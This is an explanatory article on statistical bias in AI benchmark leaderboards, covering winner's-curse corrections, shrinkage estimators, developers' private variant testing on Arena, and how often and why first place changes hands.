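1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats. Each task comes with the results of all 173 models, so any tendency of models to fail together carries over.
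2. Rank the models on the drawn tasks, and note how far the winner's score on them exceeds the same model's score on all 500.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the excess.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500.

The usual bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time and underestimate the winner's curse. Two models with equal true scores will almost never have equal measured scores. In a resample of 500 tasks, the new noise is about as large as this chance gap, so the model that was lucky the first time starts with an advantage, as if it were really better. Drawing fewer tasks makes the new noise larger than the gap, so each model again has a nearly equal chance of scoring higher. Xu and colleagues prove that this removes the main part of the bias as the number of tasks grows, provided the models fall into groups with exactly equal true scores within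 each group and real gaps between groups.

If the resamples are too small, the noise hides real differences as well. In the example with true scores of 50% and 60%, the actual inflation is 0.008 points, but the method subtracts 0.18 points when it draws 268 tasks and 0.82 when it draws 41. Xu and colleagues set the resample size at N^0.9, where N is the number of tasks, before looking at any results.

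On SWE-bench Verified, two entries shared first place with 79.2%, both built on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus. The correction for first place is 1.12 points, but because the two entries tie for first and second, Xu and colleagues average the corrections for those positions and subtract 0.90 from each score, which leaves 78.3%. The third entry's corrected score drops from 78.8% to 78.2%, so its gap to the leaders shrinks from 0.4 points to 0.1.

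They repeated the analysis on 14 benchmarks, and the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It exceeded 1 point on seven of them. A selection shows what matters:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% |
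| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% |
| LiveBench, three categories pooled | 318 | 81 | 77.6% | 77.4% |
| WildBench, prompts from real users | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% |

The airline test has only seven models and SWE-bench Verified has 173, but the airline test's correction is more than three times as large because scores based on its 50 tasks depend much more on luck. The pooled LiveBench score needs little correction because its leader is well ahead and came first in 99% of the resamples.

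The size of these corrections matters most when a developer announces a new record. In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues find that seven of these rises were smaller than 0.90 points, their estimate of how much the current leaders' score is inflated. The comparison is loose, because the estimate describes the board of February 2026 rather than the boards on which those records were set. Each old record was probably inflated too, so a new model had to beat a score that was itself too high. But whatever the exact inflation, each of the seven rises was at most four tasks, and a significant lead needs six.

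### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues checked the method on real data by randomly splitting each benchmark's tasks into two halves. They ranked the models on one half, then looked up the winner's score on the other half, which played no part in choosing the winner. The difference between the winner's two scores measures the inflation, though it is about 1.4 times as large as on the full test because scores from half the tasks are noisier. Over 200 splits of each of the 14 benchmarks, the average error in the top score was 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 points after it.

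The correction worked less well on some benchmarks than the average suggests. It cut the error from 1.96 points to 0.18 on SWE-bench Verified, but only from 7.83 to 3.22 on LiveBench's instruction-following test. On the pooled LiveBench score and Tau2-Bench's telecom test, it made the top score less accurate. The winner's score was about 0.2 points too high on both before the correction, and 0.6 and 0.4 points too low, respectively, after it. Both boards have a clear leader, and the method is known to subtract too much in that case.

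As a second check, Xu and colleagues simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction cut that to 0.21 points, while the ordinary bootstrap left 0.46. However, the typical error in any one winner's score, in either direction, fell only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction reduces the upward bias but not the random noise.

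Adding tasks reduces both parts, but halving the inflation takes four times as many tasks, as does halving the width of a confidence interval. For SWE-bench Verified, Xu and colleagues estimate that holding the expected inflation to half a point would take about 2,500 tasks, and holding it to a tenth of a point would take about 63,000. These figures assume that the same models compete and that the leaders are truly tied.

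The correction also depends on the resample size. For first place on SWE-bench Verified, resamples of 12 to 268 tasks give corrections of 1.91 to 1.12 points, and the published figure is the lowest in that range. The method resamples only tasks, so it does not account for other sources of error, such as biased AI judges and leaked test material.

### Shrinking scores toward the average

The other common remedy is to pull every score toward the average of the group. Extreme scores contain more luck than ordinary ones, so they should move furthest. The formula is

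```
shrunk score = average + B × (score − average)

B = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)
```

If the scores are no more spread out than luck alone would make them, B is near zero and every model gets roughly the average. If they are much more spread out than that, B is near one and the scores hardly move. The variance of the true scores is unknown, but one can estimate B from the data as 1 − (n − 3)σ²/S, where S is the sum of the squared distances of the n scores from their average. Willard James and Charles Stein proved in 1961 that estimates of this kind have a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. The version that shrinks toward the group's own average needs at least four scores.

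Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested this on baseball. They took 18 players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and predicted each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produced a hit) for the rest of the season. After 45 attempts, luck accounts for most of the differences between players. Efron and Morris estimated B at 0.21, so their prediction for each player kept only about a fifth of his distance from the group average.

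| Player | First 45 attempts | Shrunk estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .281 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .277 | .222 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

All eight players at the top of the early table did worse afterwards, and all eight at the bottom did better. The raw averages had 3.5 times the total squared error of the shrunk averages, and the shrunk average was closer for 15 of the 18 players.

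Clemente was one of the three exceptions. He led the table with an early average that was too high, but shrinkage lowered it so much that it ended up slightly further from his later average than the raw figure had been. His earlier seasons had shown that he was an outstanding hitter, but the method treated him as one of the group. Efron, in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, shows the same effect in a simulation of ten values, one of them far from the rest. Shrinkage lowered the total error but nearly doubled the squared error for the outlier. One compromise is to limit how far any estimate may move. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's estimate becomes .334, and the group loses only about 10% of the gain from shrinkage.

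This weakness matters for leaderboards because readers care most about the top model. The effect of shrinking toward the average also depends on which models are included in the average. In the simulated leaderboards of Xu and colleagues, shrinkage based on all 173 models removed only 22% of the winner's inflation, leaving 1.10 of the 1.41 points. This is probably because scores on such a board vary widely between old and new models, so B is close to one and the scores shrink very little. The inflation depends on how close together the best few models are, and the spread of the whole board is a poor guide to that. Shrinking toward the average of only the leading models would have more effect, but someone would have to use the noisy scores to decide which models are leading.

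Shrinkage keeps the models in the same order when all the scores have the same standard error, but it can change which model comes first when some scores are noisier than others. Efron and Morris also analysed rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above what its residents' ages would predict, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second-highest was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. After shrinkage, the first city fell to 3.5% and twelfth place, while the second fell only to 19% and ranked first. A new model that tops a vote-based leaderboard after relatively few votes is in a similar position to the first city.

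Neither remedy can account for unpublished scores. If a developer privately tests twenty versions of a model and submits only the best, which version scores best depends partly on luck, and a correction based on the public entries leaves out the other nineteen.

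## How extra entries and private tests raise a developer's best score

When people compare developers or countries by their best models, each side's score is a maximum, so the winner's curse raises both scores, and it raises the score of the side with more entries further. Developers often add several entries at once. On 13 October 2026, Arena added eight entries to its web search leaderboard, four from OpenAI and three from Anthropic.

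### Two entries against twenty

Suppose every model that developers A and B enter has a true score of 79.2% on a 500-task test. A enters 2 models and B enters 20. Each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the largest of 2 errors averages 0.56 standard errors and the largest of 20 averages 1.87. On average, A's best score will therefore be about 1.0 point too high and B's about 3.4, so B will appear to lead by 2.4 points. That is three times the median rise in the SWE-bench Verified record during 2025.

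If the models' scores are correlated, B's average lead shrinks, but B leads just as often. With a correlation of 0.5, the average lead drops to 1.7 points. Each of the 22 models is still equally likely to come first, and 20 of them are B's, so B takes first place 91% of the time.

Each additional entry raises a developer's expected best score by less than the one before. A's second model added 1.0 point, while B would gain only about 0.5 points by going from 20 models to 40.

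The spread of the entries matters more than their number. Hjort (2026) points out in *Anyone for chess?* that the expected maximum grows only slowly with the size of a group but in direct proportion to its standard deviation. Suppose a trait averages 100 in two countries, with a standard deviation of 15 in the first and 16 in the second. If the second country has a million people, the first needs more than five million to expect an equally high top value. (Hjort says it needs 15% more people, but the logarithm of the population, not the population itself, has to be about 14% larger.) Similarly, a developer whose models differ a lot gains more from each extra entry than one whose models are nearly identical.

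### The argument over numbers in chess

Far more men than women play competitive chess, and nearly all the highest-rated players are men. Chess researchers have argued for years about how much of the gap between the best men and the best women comes from this difference in numbers. Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues (2009), in *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?*, compared the 100 best German men with the 100 best German women. Germany had about 16 male players for every female one, and the top men were rated 353 points higher on average. If men's and women's ratings followed the same bell curve, the difference in numbers alone would produce a gap of 341 points, about 96% of the real one.

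The main reply concerns the bell curve. *Scientific Explanations of the Performance Gender Gap in Chess and Science* (Brancaccio and Gobet, 2023) reviews the debate (Gobet is also an author of the 2009 study). It reports that in 2010 the epidemiologist Michael Knapp pointed out that the same calculation predicts a rating of 3010 for the best German player, when no German was rated above 2700. Knapp used players' positions in the rating list instead and found that numbers explained about 66% of the gap. *Men, women and chess skill* (Zaragatski, 2014) gives Knapp's range as 41 to 71%. When another researcher, Blanch, applied Knapp's method to 24 countries, the share ranged from 53% in Russia to 88% in Slovakia.

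Smerdon defends the original approach in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2*, arguing that a method based on positions ignores how far apart the players are. He accepts that there is some evidence of a remaining gap among top professionals. Wiesend (2022), in *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*, calls the 96% figure circular because the study assumed that the two groups have the same distribution of skill. That criticism is fair if someone reads the figure as proof that the distributions are equal, since the calculation shows only how large a gap equal distributions could produce.

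A shuffling test doesn't assume that ratings follow a bell curve. In *What gender gap in chess?*, Ma (2020) pooled the ratings of 17,899 men and 1,165 women, all adult Indian players, and split them at random into groups of those two sizes 100,000 times. The best player in the larger group was ahead by 153 points on average, and the real gap between the best man and the best woman was 167. The test is weak, though, because the random gaps had a standard deviation of 93 points, so even a real gap of 300 points would not have stood out much.

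Comparing whole groups is a more sensitive test. Hjort shuffled all 15,424 active players with international ratings of at least 2100 and looked at the spread of ratings as well as the top. The men's ratings had a standard deviation of 120 points and the women's 98, a far larger difference than the shuffles produced. Hjort concludes that variability is the main reason for the gap at the very top. But a higher average among all men, including those rated below 2100, would also widen the men's spread above that line, so this result doesn't settle the matter either.

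None of these researchers doubts that the top-rated player is really stronger than the others. Ratings rest on many games and keep changing with new ones, so a larger group's champion is rated higher mainly because that player is stronger, and only slightly because of luck. Extra entries can raise an AI developer's best score either because one of the models is better or only through luck, and the published score doesn't show which.

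### Twenty-seven private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names, and a developer can try many variants and release only the one that scores best. Readers of the leaderboard can count the entries they see but not these private ones.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how common this was. Their data covered about 2 million battles (Arena's word for contests between two models) and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private variants, they collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and the models' answers about their own identity. They found 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Arena's separate board for image questions had 16 more from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. According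 to the paper's conference version, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena, and they disclose this. Cohere had four private variants in the same period, which the researchers say it submitted for the study.

One paper estimated the advantage by simulating a developer whose variants have an average score of 1,200 and who keeps only the best. Its main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but its summary box gives about 100 points from 10. For normally distributed scores, these gains imply standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points, so the two gains can't both describe the same set of variants. In another simulation, a weaker family of models with several private tries outranked a stronger family with a single entry.

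In March 2025, researchers submitted the same model, Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, to the real leaderboard under two names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

The 17-point gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise. Their intervals extend about 21 points to each side, so if these are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical models would then differ by 12 points on average, and publishing the higher of the two scores would raise the developer's score by about 6 points on average.

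The 38-point gap between the different versions is about 2.2 standard errors of the difference, which gives a p-value of about 0.03. This is modest evidence that one version really was better at winning votes.

### Picking luck and picking a better variant

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by LMArena (now Arena), puts the effect of private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the effect shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also disputes the charge of favouritism, saying that Arena had published its rules on private tests in March 2024, that any developer could run such tests, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI.

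*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, argues that the size of the simulated gain depends entirely on how much spread the researchers gave their variants, and that the simulation never used the Bradley–Terry model. The researchers had to choose the spread with or without that model. But the main text of their paper describes simulated battles and Bradley–Terry scores, so the two sides disagree about what the simulation did.

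The note's more important objection is that the simulation mixes up two effects. Variants can have different true scores, and choosing the best of them is a real improvement. Their measured scores also include luck, and choosing the luckiest is not. If the true scores of M variants have a standard deviation of τ and each measured score has a standard error of σ, then for normally distributed scores

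```
best measured score − average variant = E[max of M] × √(σ² + τ²)

real share = τ² / (σ² + τ²)        luck share = σ² / (σ² + τ²)
```

The real share is the same quantity as the B in the shrinkage formula. On recent Arena tables, models with about 3,000 votes have intervals of about ±11 points, so σ is about 5.6. With 20 variants, the gain then divides as follows:

| Spread of the variants' true scores (τ) | Gain in measured score | Real improvement | Luck |
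|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical variants) | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 5.6 | 14.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 21.4 | 16.3 | 5.1 |
| 26 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 2.2 |

The bottom row gives the 50-point gain that Singh and colleagues report for 20 variants, and nearly all of it would be real improvement. Arena's estimate assumes identical variants. For 50 of them, the formula gives 2.25 × 5.6, or about 13 points, close to the 11 that Arena found in its own simulation. The two estimates differ so much largely because only the first includes real differences between variants.

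It is unclear how much a developer's variants differ in practice. The two versions of Aya-Vision-32B suggest a τ of roughly 24 points, but an estimate from one pair of models could easily be far off.

### Old votes and new votes

Whether luck stays in the published score depends on which votes the score uses. If Arena published the winning variant's score from the selection stage without collecting more votes, the full effect of luck would remain. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it considers a variant's score stable. With 1,000 votes, the standard error is about 10 points, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would score about 19 points too high. Singh and colleagues are right to worry about such a score.

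If Arena discarded the old votes and scored the released model only on new ones, the luck would disappear completely, because the new votes played no part in the choice. Arena's claim that the effect fades describes a case between these two, where old and new votes count together. The bias then shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total:

```
remaining luck = original luck × old votes / (old votes + new votes)
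```

If luck adds 11 points to an Arena score based on 3,000 votes, 3,000 new votes reduce that to 5.5 points and 27,000 reduce it to about 1. Newly released models have had the least time to collect votes. In a copy of Arena's table from before Gemini 4 Neon joined it, a Google model was first with 1,526 points from 4,273 votes, and another Google model was second with 1,522 from 20,779. If a developer had picked a model from ten identical variants based on 4,273 votes, and the score still rested on those votes, luck would be expected to add about 8 points, twice the lead. The table doesn't show how many variants a developer tried, so readers can't tell whether a score needs this adjustment.

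Private testing also gives developers more data, an advantage that new votes can't remove. Developers that run their own models on Arena receive the questions that users ask those models. According to Singh and colleagues, going from one variant to three raised Cohere's share of the questions from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained a model on different mixtures of data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when 70% of the mixture came from Arena. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. If it does, the trained model is better at winning votes on Arena, though perhaps not at other work.

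### Llama 4 and Arena's rules today

Meta's Arena entry for the Llama 4 release raised a different problem, because it was not the model that the public could download. In a statement quoted by the developer and blogger Simon Willison (April 2025), Arena explained that Meta had customised the entry, an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick, to suit human preferences and should have made this clearer. Arena then added the downloadable version.

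More votes on the experimental version would not have corrected this. Voters may really have preferred that version, but it was not the model people could download. In Arena's table of 22 November 2026, the released Maverick ranks 260th of 427. Much of that is due to newer models, but Maverick also ranks below a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that came out eight months before it.

Arena's rules now partly address both problems. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated 30 April), developers can still test several variants at once, as capacity allows. Each variant runs under an anonymous label until its score is stable or the developer withdraws it. Arena then gives the developer the results privately and takes the variant off the site. If the developer later releases that model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

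A developer can also put a model on Arena up to two weeks before its wider release. It must then confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ.

The rule on preliminary scores is broader than the one LMArena proposed in 2025, which would have applied only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel. It is also less specific, since the 2025 proposal required 2,000 new votes and the current rule sets no number. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing the score of every private variant and setting a public limit, such as three, on how many a developer can test at once. The current policy does neither. Publishing every score would let readers estimate how much luck contributed to the best one, while new votes remove that luck but don't show how many variants the developer tried.

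### Ranking models and ranking developers

Extra entries also affect the ranks of other developers' models. Midgard Finance's *AI Model Tracker* compared the two kinds of rank on Arena's board of 383 models in August 2026:

| Developer | Rank among developers | Rank of its best model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 8 |
| Meta | 3 | 11 |
| Alibaba | 4 | 13 |
| Moonshot AI | 5 | 14 |
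| OpenAI | 6 | 18 |
| Mistral AI | 18 | 74 |

Anthropic held the first seven places, so Google DeepMind's best model ranked eighth even though only one developer was ahead of it. OpenAI's best model was behind 17 models from five developers. If each developer had entered only its best model, OpenAI's would have ranked sixth with the same score.

The pattern was similar in the autumn, after Google had taken the lead. In the copy of Arena's table from before Gemini 4 Neon was added, Google, Anthropic and Meta hold 19 of the top 20 places. OpenAI is the fifth-ranked developer, but its best model is 23rd. It is 41 points behind the leader, so it would be expected to win 44% of votes between the two. A reader who saw only the rank would probably expect a much bigger difference.

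Because some models appear at two settings, Anthropic's eight places in Arena's top fifteen of 22 November belong to only six models.

Ranking developers by their best model avoids this crowding, but developers with more entries still have an advantage. Singh and colleagues found that developers with more public models on Arena tended to have higher top scores. That could be because extra entries raise the maximum, or because developers with more money and staff make better models and also release more of them. The chess data are ambiguous in the same way, since the number of women who play may depend on how well women expect to do.

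The number of developers is easier to check when comparing countries. Midgard Finance lists 12 American and 12 Chinese developers, so the United States' lead on that board in August didn't come from having more developers. The top three developers on the board were all American. If the 24 developers were split at random into two groups of 12, the top three would all land in the same group about 22% of the time. So the top three places are weak evidence that American developers are better as a group, even if the best American model was ahead of the best Chinese one.

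## Why first place changes hands so often

First place on a leaderboard can change because a developer releases a better model, because measurement error reorders models that are nearly equal, or because the people who run the leaderboard revise it. A list of past leaders does not distinguish among these causes.

### How long models stay first

Epoch AI measured how long each leader of its Capabilities Index stayed in first place, from its release to the release of the next model with a higher score. GPT-4 led for a year. Between then and June 2026, 17 other models held first place, for a median of about seven weeks.

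| Model | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. It notes that several leads would last moderately longer if it counted only significant changes.

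The figures for Arena are less certain. In *AI models are losing their crown after just 35 days*, Smith summarises an Arena analysis of every leading model since mid-2023. The average leader held first place for about 35 days, and most had left the top five within five months. Smith doesn't explain how the analysis treated ties.

The two boards differ partly because they date a lead differently. Epoch AI assigns scores in retrospect and dates Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 from its release on 29 February 2024. On Arena, a new model must first collect votes. Willison (2024), in *27th March 2024*, linked to the news that Claude 3 had just passed GPT-4 there for the first time, four weeks after the release.

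Developers change places much less often than models do. In the index data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, the leading model changed 12 times after September 2024, but in seven of those cases one OpenAI model replaced another. The lead passed between developers only five times:

| Developer in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
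| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 (to 1 September) |

OpenAI led the Epoch index throughout the first five months of 2026, but news coverage can give a different impression. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, written in spring 2026, describes leaders rising and falling every few months, with the lead passing from OpenAI to Google, then to Anthropic, and perhaps back to OpenAI. It reports that some companies avoid long commitments to one model for this reason. But Axios judges Google partly by market share, Anthropic by business revenue and OpenAI's recovery by benchmarks.

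### Taking turns in a rising field

Frequent changes of leader don't require any developer to get ahead of the others. Suppose five developers are equally good, each releases a model every quarter, and their releases are evenly spaced. The index rises by 14 points a year, and every new model lands exactly on that trend. Then

```
time between releases = 91 days / 5 = 18 days

lead of each new model = 14 points × 18 / 365 = 0.7 points
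```

Every release takes first place, so the lead changes about 20 times a year and always belongs to whoever released last. On the day that developer A releases a model, the board looks like this:

| Developer | Days since its last release | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 18 | 0.7 |
| C | 37 | 1.4 |
| D | 55 | 2.1 |
| E | 73 | 2.8 |

Developer E appears to be well behind, but it will be first 18 days later. The whole 2.8-point spread comes from release timing. If one developer released twice as often as the others, still at even intervals, it would lead for a third of the year without being any better.

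To remove the effect of release date, one can compare each model with the trend on the day it came out, using the trend line that Epoch AI publishes week by week. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the trend stood at 161.95, so the model's score of 162.48 was 0.5 points above it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April, when the trend stood at 160.13, so its score of 161.71 was 1.6 points above. Fable 5 took first place, but GPT-5.5 Pro was further above the trend at its release.

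The same adjustment widens the gap between the leading American and Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored about 5 points lower than Fable 5 but came out five weeks later. It was 6.1 points below the trend for its release date, and the adjusted gap is 6.6 points, or five to six months of progress.

These adjustments depend on an uncertain trend. Epoch AI's 90% prediction range for a new leading model on 9 June ran from 158.9 to 166.9, so the 1-point difference between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 is well within the usual scatter. The trend also ends at Fable 5, so the comparison with Kimi K3 extends it by five weeks.

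### What measurement error adds

The five-developer example assumes perfect measurement. Suppose instead that each score has an independent error, with a standard error of 2 points (about what Epoch AI's interval for Fable 5 implies), and that scores stay fixed after publication. The lead then changes hands less often than it does with perfect measurement.

A new model must now beat every earlier score, including the lucky ones. Its true score is 0.7 points above that of the model before it, 1.4 above the one before that, and so on. In units of the standard error, each step is c = 0.35, and the chance of taking first place is

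```
P(new model takes first place) = ∫ φ(x) × Φ(x + c) × Φ(x + 2c) × Φ(x + 3c) × ... dx
```

Here x is the new model's own error, φ is the normal bell curve, and each Φ is the chance that one earlier model doesn't score higher. The new model has about a 41% chance of taking first place. The lead therefore changes every 45 days on average, and each new leader beats the old one by about 1.7 points.

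First place on the real index changes hands at a similar pace. It changed 12 times between September 2024 and June 2026, once every 53 days on average, with a mean gain of 2.2 points. But equal developers would share the lead roughly equally, and OpenAI made ten of the 13 leading models, so the example can explain how often the lead changed but not who led.

The errors also make the leaders look better than they are. In this example, a model that takes first place scores about 1.6 points too high on average, more than twice its real improvement of 0.7 points over the model before it. In the 59% of cases where a new model doesn't take first place, an older, weaker model keeps it.

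If scores are fixed, measurement error alone can't keep first place changing at a steady rate. When equally good models join a board one at a time, the tenth has a 1 in 10 chance of taking first place and the hundredth has 1 in 100. Twenty such models would produce 3.6 leaders on average, and a hundred only 5.2. A record that keeps rising for years is therefore good evidence that models in general are improving, even when no single change of leader is statistically significant.

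On Arena, scores move after publication because votes keep arriving, so two models can swap places with no new release. Just before Gemini 4 Neon joined the table, the top two models were 4 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is about 5 points. If both scores are unbiased, there is roughly a one in five chance that more votes would eventually reverse the order, though Google would still lead because both models are Google's.

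### When the board itself changes

Because Epoch AI refits its whole index from time to time, three sets of scores that it has published give different figures for the same models. Epoch AI's study of whether progress has sped up uses data to December 2025, its note on how long leads last uses data to June 2026, and its trend analysis uses the file of 1 September:

| Model | Data to December 2025 | Data to June 2026 | 1 September 2026 |
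|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 (151.54–158.38) | 153.43 (150.88–160.43) | 153.06 (151.28–155.05) |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 (148.95–156.95) | 153.75 (151.23–160.30) | 153.31 (151.68–155.05) |
| o3 | 146.76 (143.86–148.87) | 147.10 (144.35–152.96) | 147.06 (145.34–148.51) |

Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 1.96 points at first, then trailed it by 0.32 and later by 0.25. That 2.2-point swing is as large as the average margin by which a new leader has taken first place. GPT-5.2 was only weeks old in the first set of data, while o3, already eight months old, moved by about 0.3 points.

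The intervals changed too. Gemini 3 Pro's went from 6.8 points wide to 9.6, then to 3.8. New results alone would usually narrow intervals, so Epoch AI probably changed how it calculates them.

A score added late can also change who appears to have led in the past. The December data have no score for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro is still first at the end of the year. In the September file, GPT-5.2 Pro has a score of 155.07, which ends Google's lead on 11 December after 23 days.

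Even the length of a lead depends on which release date Epoch AI records. Epoch counts o1's lead as 98 days, ending on 25 March 2025. But the release date of the next leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is 31 March in the September file and 9 April in the December data. Those dates would make o1's lead 104 or 113 days.

Epoch AI found that adding models from before 2023 and refitting the index barely changed the rankings. The largest move was five places, from 97th to 102nd. That is reassuring about the index as a whole, but a swap between first and second place, though a tiny change in a list of 149 models, would change the leader.

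Arena's changelog records more deliberate revisions. In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to votes between models that had been compared less often, which widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties. In September 2025, it started removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns. In July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four boards, including those for coding and search, using only votes from 1 July onwards, without giving a reason in the changelog entry.

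Arena sometimes changes what a score measures. Its Agent Arena, which ranks models on multi-step work with tools, used to measure how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so a model that never failed got no credit for avoiding failures. In October 2026 Arena switched to counting failures per command and reported that many models moved on the leaderboard.

The rule for awarding places matters as well. In October 2025, LMArena's text board showed four models in first place:

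| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 1,451 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | Anthropic | 1,446 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Anthropic | 1,445 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 1,441 |

LMArena used to give each model the best place that its confidence interval allowed. It later switched to the raw rank, which has no ties, so the same scores would now put Gemini 2.5 Pro alone in first place. A count of leaders would therefore be lower after the change, even if the models were just as close.

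A model's true score also changes when voters start casting different kinds of votes. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* examined votes from April to July 2025, when a new version of the site let people continue a conversation after voting. About 30% of the votes came from these later turns. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, although none of the models had changed.

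New entries arrive frequently. The changelog lists 13 additions to the Text Arena in September 2026, from seven developers. Arena also removes models, and every model ranked below a removed entry moves up a place. In June, it dropped Meta's Muse Spark from its coding board.

### Telling a real change from noise

The simplest check on a new leader is to compare its lead with the error in the scores. In Epoch AI's September file, 11 of the 12 new leaders since 2024 replaced a model with a published 90% interval. Six of those 11 scored inside the old leader's interval, including Claude Fable 5 and o3. This check is rough because the models' errors are correlated, but it separates weak cases from strong ones like o1, which scored more than 4 points above the top of o1-mini's interval.

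Another check is whether the new order lasts. It only works with new data, because an update that reuses most of the old votes will usually repeat the old result. For two equally good models, the chance that an update keeps them in the same order is

```
P(same order) = 1/2 + arcsin(√f) / π
```

where f is the share of the updated votes that were already there before. If the votes double, f is 0.5 and equal models keep their order 75% of the time. If the new votes make up only a tenth of the total, they keep it 90% of the time. A model that stays first through several small updates has therefore shown very little. If the board counted only new votes each time, equal models would keep their order half the time, and only about 3% of the time over five updates in a row.

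A third approach is to let strength drift in the model that produces the ratings. Chess ratings work this way. As LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, the standard Elo system assumes that a player's performance changes over time, so recent games should count for more. LMSYS, the group that started Chatbot Arena, used Elo ratings at first. After each game, the rating changes by

```
new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)
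```

The Elo rule scores a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. A large K makes the rating respond quickly to real changes in strength, but also to luck. Suppose K is 4 and a model of constant strength plays equally strong opponents with fixed ratings. However many votes arrive, its rating keeps varying around the correct value with a standard deviation of about 19 points. A Bradley–Terry fit to 10,000 votes against the same opponents would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 7-point lead at the top of Arena in November 2026 would be too small to distinguish from the random variation under the Elo rule.

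The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that athletes' skills change over a career, whereas AI models don't change between releases. Old votes on a model are therefore as informative as new ones, as long as the voters stay the same. There may be exceptions. *Arena AI Model ELO History*, a hobbyist's tracker of Arena scores, warns that companies may quietly switch to cheaper, less precise versions of a model at busy times.

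A developer's strength does drift, because it keeps releasing new models. A basic model of this has two parts:

```
strength now = strength at last release + drift        (standard deviation τ)

measured score = strength now + error                  (standard deviation σ)
```

Here strength means the distance from the trend, which removes the general rise in scores. The best estimate after each release is the old estimate plus a fraction g of the surprise:

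```
new estimate = old estimate + g × (measured score − old estimate)
```

After many releases, g settles at a value that depends on how fast strength drifts compared with the size of the errors. If τ equals σ, g is 0.62, so one good release changes the estimate a lot. If τ is a tenth of σ, g is only about 0.10, and only a run of good releases changes the estimate much.

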